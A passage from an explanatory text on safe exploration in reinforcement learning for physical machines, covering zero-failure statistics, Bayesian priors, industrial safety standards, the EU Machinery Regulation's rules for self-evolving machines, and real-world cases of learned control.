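Five runs without a failure do not rule out a failure rate of 45 per cent, because a machine with that rate still has a 5 per cent chance of completing five runs without failing. They also do not suggest that the rate is near 45 per cent. Some statisticians use a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5 per cent in the upper tail and raises the upper limit for five runs to 52 per cent.

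What counts as a trial has to match the claim being tested. Wendl and colleagues trained their race car five times and Vignola and colleagues trained theirs three times, and both compared average costs with a budget instead of counting runs without contact. Even if no car had touched a tyre, the upper limit on the risk of a whole training run would be 45 per cent for the first study and 63 per cent for the second. The three runs in the second study contained 225 episodes, which would give a limit of 1.3 per cent on the average risk per episode. That is a much weaker claim about training, because a 1.3 per cent risk in each of 75 episodes adds up to a 63 per cent risk for the run.

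A policy also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing the test. If the team wants to show a risk below 0.1 per cent and the true risk is half that, the chance of 3,000 clean trials is 22 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of passing, the true risk has to be about 28 times lower than the limit. If the team decides in advance to tolerate one failure, it needs about 4,700 trials. At one minute per reset of the cart, 3,000 trials need 50 hours of resets. Vignola and colleagues name manual resets as a practical difficulty for their method.

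The formula is also valid only if the trials are independent. If the cart makes 3,000 clean runs over ten dry days, the team has plenty of evidence about dry floors but very little about how often the floor is wet. Each day counts as only one trial for that question, so the upper limit on the share of wet days is 26 per cent.

### Adding outside knowledge to a few clean runs

Engineers usually know something about a machine before they test it, but the formula above leaves this knowledge out. A Bayesian calculation includes it as a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, which is then updated with the trial results. *Noninformative* priors are meant to express ignorance, but the result depends on which one is used. With a uniform prior, in which every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, the chance of failure in the next run is 14 per cent after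 five runs without a failure. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, it is 8 per cent.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to noninformative priors partly because they can give conflicting advice like this. The paper also warns that a deliberately high estimate can lead to bad decisions later. A team that uses 45 per cent as the cart's crash risk when comparing it with another machine may reject the cart even if it is the safer of the two. The paper recommends being "candid" instead of "conservative", which means putting all the available information into the prior and then using the whole resulting distribution.

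This is sound advice, but a few trials still contribute little. Suppose experience with similar carts suggests a crash rate of about 1 in 100, and the team gives this experience the weight of 100 earlier runs. Five runs without a crash lower the estimate from 1 per cent to 0.95 per cent. Nearly all the evidence for a low risk comes from the other carts, so the team has to defend its claim that they are similar.

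A team can also learn more from each trial by measuring how close the machine came to failure. Thirty stops with an average gap of 15 cm and a standard deviation of 2 cm look far safer than thirty with an average gap of 3 cm, even though neither set includes a crash. But to estimate a risk as small as one in a thousand from these gaps, the team must assume a shape for the tail of the distribution, and a normal distribution fitted to trials on a dry floor would again fail to account for a wet one.

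### Evidence about a policy that has since changed

So far the policy has stayed the same from one trial to the next. During learning it changes, often after every episode. Let p_i be the risk of the policy in episode i. A series of n clean episodes then limits only the total:

p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n ≤ 3, with 95 per cent confidence

This holds even if the learner chooses each policy based on earlier results. It means the average risk of the policies so far is at most 3/n, but the latest policy can be far more dangerous than average.

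Suppose the cart's deceleration varies from run to run, with a mean of 4 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². It brakes from 1 m in 99 episodes, with a 0.003 per cent risk of crashing in each, and from 0.55 m in the hundredth, with a 23 per cent risk. The chance of completing all 100 episodes without a crash is 76 per cent. If that happens, the team can correctly conclude that the average risk was below 3 per cent, but the policy from the last episode, which it is about to run again, crashes in almost one run in four.

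The team can count the earlier episodes as evidence about the latest policy only if it makes an assumption that connects them. With the cart, it can assume that braking earlier is never more dangerous. Three hundred clean runs with braking at 0.60 m then support an upper limit of 1 per cent on the risk at every braking point farther from the wall, but they give no limit for 0.59 m. To set a limit for points closer to the wall, the team has to assume that risk changes gradually, and the rate of change it observes in safe conditions may be misleading. In this example, moving the braking point 1 cm closer to the wall adds about 0.3 percentage points of risk at 0.70 m and about 4 points at 0.55 m.

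The alternative is to freeze the policy and test it. Any later update that could affect safety restarts the count, so testing fifteen updates to a limit of 1 per cent each would take 4,500 clean runs. The tests also carry risk, since the first run of the frozen policy on the machine is as dangerous as any other. Direct trials therefore suit the final policy much better than they suit exploration, where the team needs to know the risk before the run.

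### Failure rates in engineering standards

The risks accepted in safe exploration research are high by the standards of industrial safety. SafePen's accepted risk in the junction task, for example, was 10 per cent per episode. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions, such as stopping a machine when someone opens its gate, into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). It sets separate limits for functions needed rarely and for those needed often or continuously.

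| Level | Probability of failing when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

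If a cart makes 60 runs an hour and has a 1 per cent risk of crashing in each, it will crash 0.6 times an hour on average. The upper limit for SIL 2 in continuous use is 600,000 times lower. The comparison is rough, because the SIL limit applies to dangerous failures of the safety function, which hurt nobody if something else stops the machine. The research also has a different aim, which is to find out whether a learner can improve at all without wrecking its hardware. Still, the gap is so large that "safe" in the title of a robotics paper means something very different from "safe" on a factory floor.

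Engineers calculate such rates from the failure records of individual parts, the amount of duplication and the share of faults that self-tests detect. Manufacturers don't confirm the rates by running a finished machine, because a single machine would have to run for about 340 years without a dangerous failure to show a rate below one per million hours. The calculation works for random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks. Mistakes in design and software have no comparable rate, so IEC 61508 prescribes development and testing methods for them.

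If the learner overestimates the brake's strength, the error affects every run and every backup that relies on that estimate. It is therefore more like a design mistake than a random hardware fault such as a stuck relay. Quantifying the risk requires a calibrated model of what the learner doesn't know, and that model depends on the assumptions that the team hoped to avoid by testing.

Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218, which was revised in 2025. By default, the 2011 edition required safety functions to have a two-channel design with at most one dangerous failure per million hours. The 2025 edition instead sets requirements for individual safety functions, and it includes limits on contact between robots and people that used to be in a separate technical specification. It also keeps a much simpler protection, a speed limit of 250 mm/s when someone works near the robot in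 manual mode at reduced speed. A cart braking at 3 m/s² stops in 1 cm from that speed, compared with 67 cm from 2 m/s.

### What the EU requires of machines that keep learning

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Its list of high-risk products includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body, rather than the manufacturer, must assess the conformity of products on this part of the list. A product can be listed partly because the existing methods of assessing its risk are uncertain.

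The technical requirements matter most for safe exploration. The manufacturer has to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and the Machinery Regulation explicitly extends this to the learning phase. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also:

- stay within its defined task and movement space
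- record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year
- remain open to correction at all times, so that its inherent safety can be maintained

The risk assessment must cover both the hazards present when the machine is sold and those the manufacturer can foresee from how the machine is intended to evolve. The section on control systems sets no numerical failure rate.

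These rules suit some safe exploration methods better than others. A fixed filter might assume a braking deceleration of at least 3 m/s² and let the learner choose any action that is safe under that assumption. The learner can then be updated without changing the safety function. If the filter raises that lower limit as it collects data, the machine is changing a safety setting, possibly to a value that is too high. On a plain reading of the rules, the manufacturer would have to show that such updates cannot lead to a hazardous situation. A theorem whose guarantee has a 5 per cent chance of failing would be a weak argument for that.

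The rules are less clear about a model that learns before sale and stays fixed afterwards. Intertek (2025), a certification company, points out that most machine learning systems in use work this way. It reads the regulation as concerned with a system's capability, not only with when the system learns, which could bring some fixed models under the stricter procedure. Intertek's interpretation has no legal force.

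The regulation would not apply to a cart that researchers build for temporary use in a laboratory, because it exempts such machines. Under this exemption, a team can lawfully accept a 10 per cent risk per episode in a laboratory, though other workplace safety rules may still apply.

The EU has already amended the Machinery Regulation through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Machinery had been subject to both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The amendment makes the Machinery Regulation the main framework. The European Commission must now add safety requirements for high-risk AI to it, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, describes the change as moving the main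 technical requirements directly into the machinery rules. Until the EU has standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those developed under the AI Act.

The amendment did not postpone the regulation itself. A Northern Ireland Assembly document on the amendment, which also takes effect there, still gives 20 January 2027 as the start date. The existing rules on self-evolving behaviour may therefore apply for about a year and a half without the detailed AI requirements.

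### Learning and tuning on working equipment

Reports that AI controls a real machine can describe three different activities. A learner may change its policy using data from the machine, an optimiser may tune a few settings of an existing controller, or a finished policy may run without learning. Degrave and colleagues (2022) did the last of these when they trained a policy in a simulator and then used it to control plasma in a Swiss fusion device. The four-legged robot in the SPiDR experiments also ran a policy trained in a simulator, without further learning. Such trials test whether the simulator was good enough, but they provide no direct evidence that exploration on the machine would have been safe.

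Data-centre cooling comes closer to learning during operation. In *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (2018), Lazic and colleagues at Google controlled temperature and airflow on a large server floor. The learner started with little prior knowledge and explored on the real equipment for a few hours, keeping its controls within safe ranges. It then regulated the floor more efficiently than the existing controllers. Cooling suits this approach because servers warm up gradually, leaving time to notice and reverse a bad action. The cart, by contrast, has less than half a second between the last safe braking point and the wall.

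In the same year, Google and DeepMind announced a system that controlled cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discarded low-confidence actions, and a local controller checked the chosen action against limits set by the operators. The operators could take back control at any time, and the ordinary control system took over if the connection failed. Energy savings grew from about 12 per cent to about 30 per cent over several months as more data came in. The companies kept the system within narrow limits, knowing this would reduce the savings.

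The announcement supports the claim that learned control can be useful on valuable equipment behind several layers of protection. It is much less informative about the learner's own safety, because it does not give the number of actions the local controller rejected or the number of times operators stepped in. Without those figures, readers cannot tell how often the learner would have caused trouble without these protections.

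*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner and colleagues, 2019) describes tuning up to 40 parameters of SwissFEL, a Swiss X-ray laser driven by an electron accelerator, to make the beam more intense within safe operating limits. The method searches along one line through the parameter space at a time, which keeps each step small enough for SafeOpt. Wendl and colleagues cite this work as a real-world success of safe Bayesian optimisation. SafeOpt has no dynamics model, which matters little for an accelerator that settles quickly after each adjustment, but a learner that has to brake, steer and recover within one episode faces a harder problem.

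Robots now learn quite demanding tasks on hardware. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms to assemble parts and handle objects. Training took about one to two and a half hours per task, and by the end the arms succeeded almost every time. A person watched the training and took over with a hand controller when the arm struggled, and the learner used these corrections as data. A low-level controller limited how hard the arm could push. Early attempts often failed, but usually the arm only missed an insertion or dropped a part.

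The trials by Wendl and colleagues and by Vignola and colleagues on race cars, and by Tokmak and colleagues on tuning a pendulum, tested safe exploration more directly because they had an explicit safety condition during learning. But they used small laboratory machines, and the runs were few. The trials in data centres and accelerators involved valuable equipment in real operation, but the surrounding protections helped keep it safe, and nobody measured how much they contributed.

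### Making failures cheap

Another approach, as with the robot arms, is to let the learner fail but make sure that failure does little harm. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), Smith, Kostrikov and Levine trained a small four-legged robot to walk in about 20 minutes without a simulator. When the robot fell, it got up and continued. Proving that it would never fall would have required knowing far more about its legs and the ground, and would have prevented only some scratches.

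Low speed does the same for the cart. If it weighs 10 kg, it carries 20 joules of kinetic energy at 2 m/s but only 0.3 joules at 0.25 m/s. A governor that holds the cart to 0.25 m/s therefore limits the energy of any collision to 0.3 joules, whether the brake decelerates the cart at 4 m/s², at 2.5 m/s², or not at all. This limit doesn't depend on a confidence set or a norm bound, but the governor must work and the cart must not be on a slope. A soft bumper that can absorb 20 joules gives similar protection at full speed.

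A person can also supervise a slow machine more effectively. If they hesitate for a quarter of a second, the cart travels about 6 cm at 0.25 m/s, compared with half a metre at full speed. Even so, supervision works best as a supplement to other safeguards. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to remove hazards through design before adding protective devices, and it allows emergency stops only as a backup. A team that starts with a light machine, low speed and padding follows the same order.

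Risk is also easier to estimate when failures do no damage. If the team only has to reset the cart after a collision, it can make 1,000 runs and count the contacts. Ten contacts give an estimated risk of 1 per cent, with an upper limit of about 1.7 per cent. The learner can learn from these failures, and the team can check whether its model predicted roughly ten. If the model predicted one, the team has found a serious error without breaking anything.

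The main weakness of this approach is that results from the padded machine may not hold for the real task. Ten contacts at 0.25 m/s don't establish the contact rate at 2 m/s, where the tyres may slip and the brake may overheat. A heavier load changes the stopping distance too. The team can raise the speed gradually and keep the bumper in place, but above some speed the bumper can no longer absorb the energy, and the team has to rely on a prediction for each further increase. Small failures can also add up. Repeated falls, for example, may loosen a joint until it breaks under a load it used to bear.

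Some machines cannot be set up so that failures do only minor damage. A drone that falls from 100 m will hit the ground hard, and an irreversible reaction in a full chemical reactor may spoil the whole batch. Padding on the wall does not protect a person who steps in front of a moving machine. Where the worst outcome is a dent, though, a bumper and a speed limit often protect better than a risk calculation, because their effect does not depend on the learner's model of the brake.
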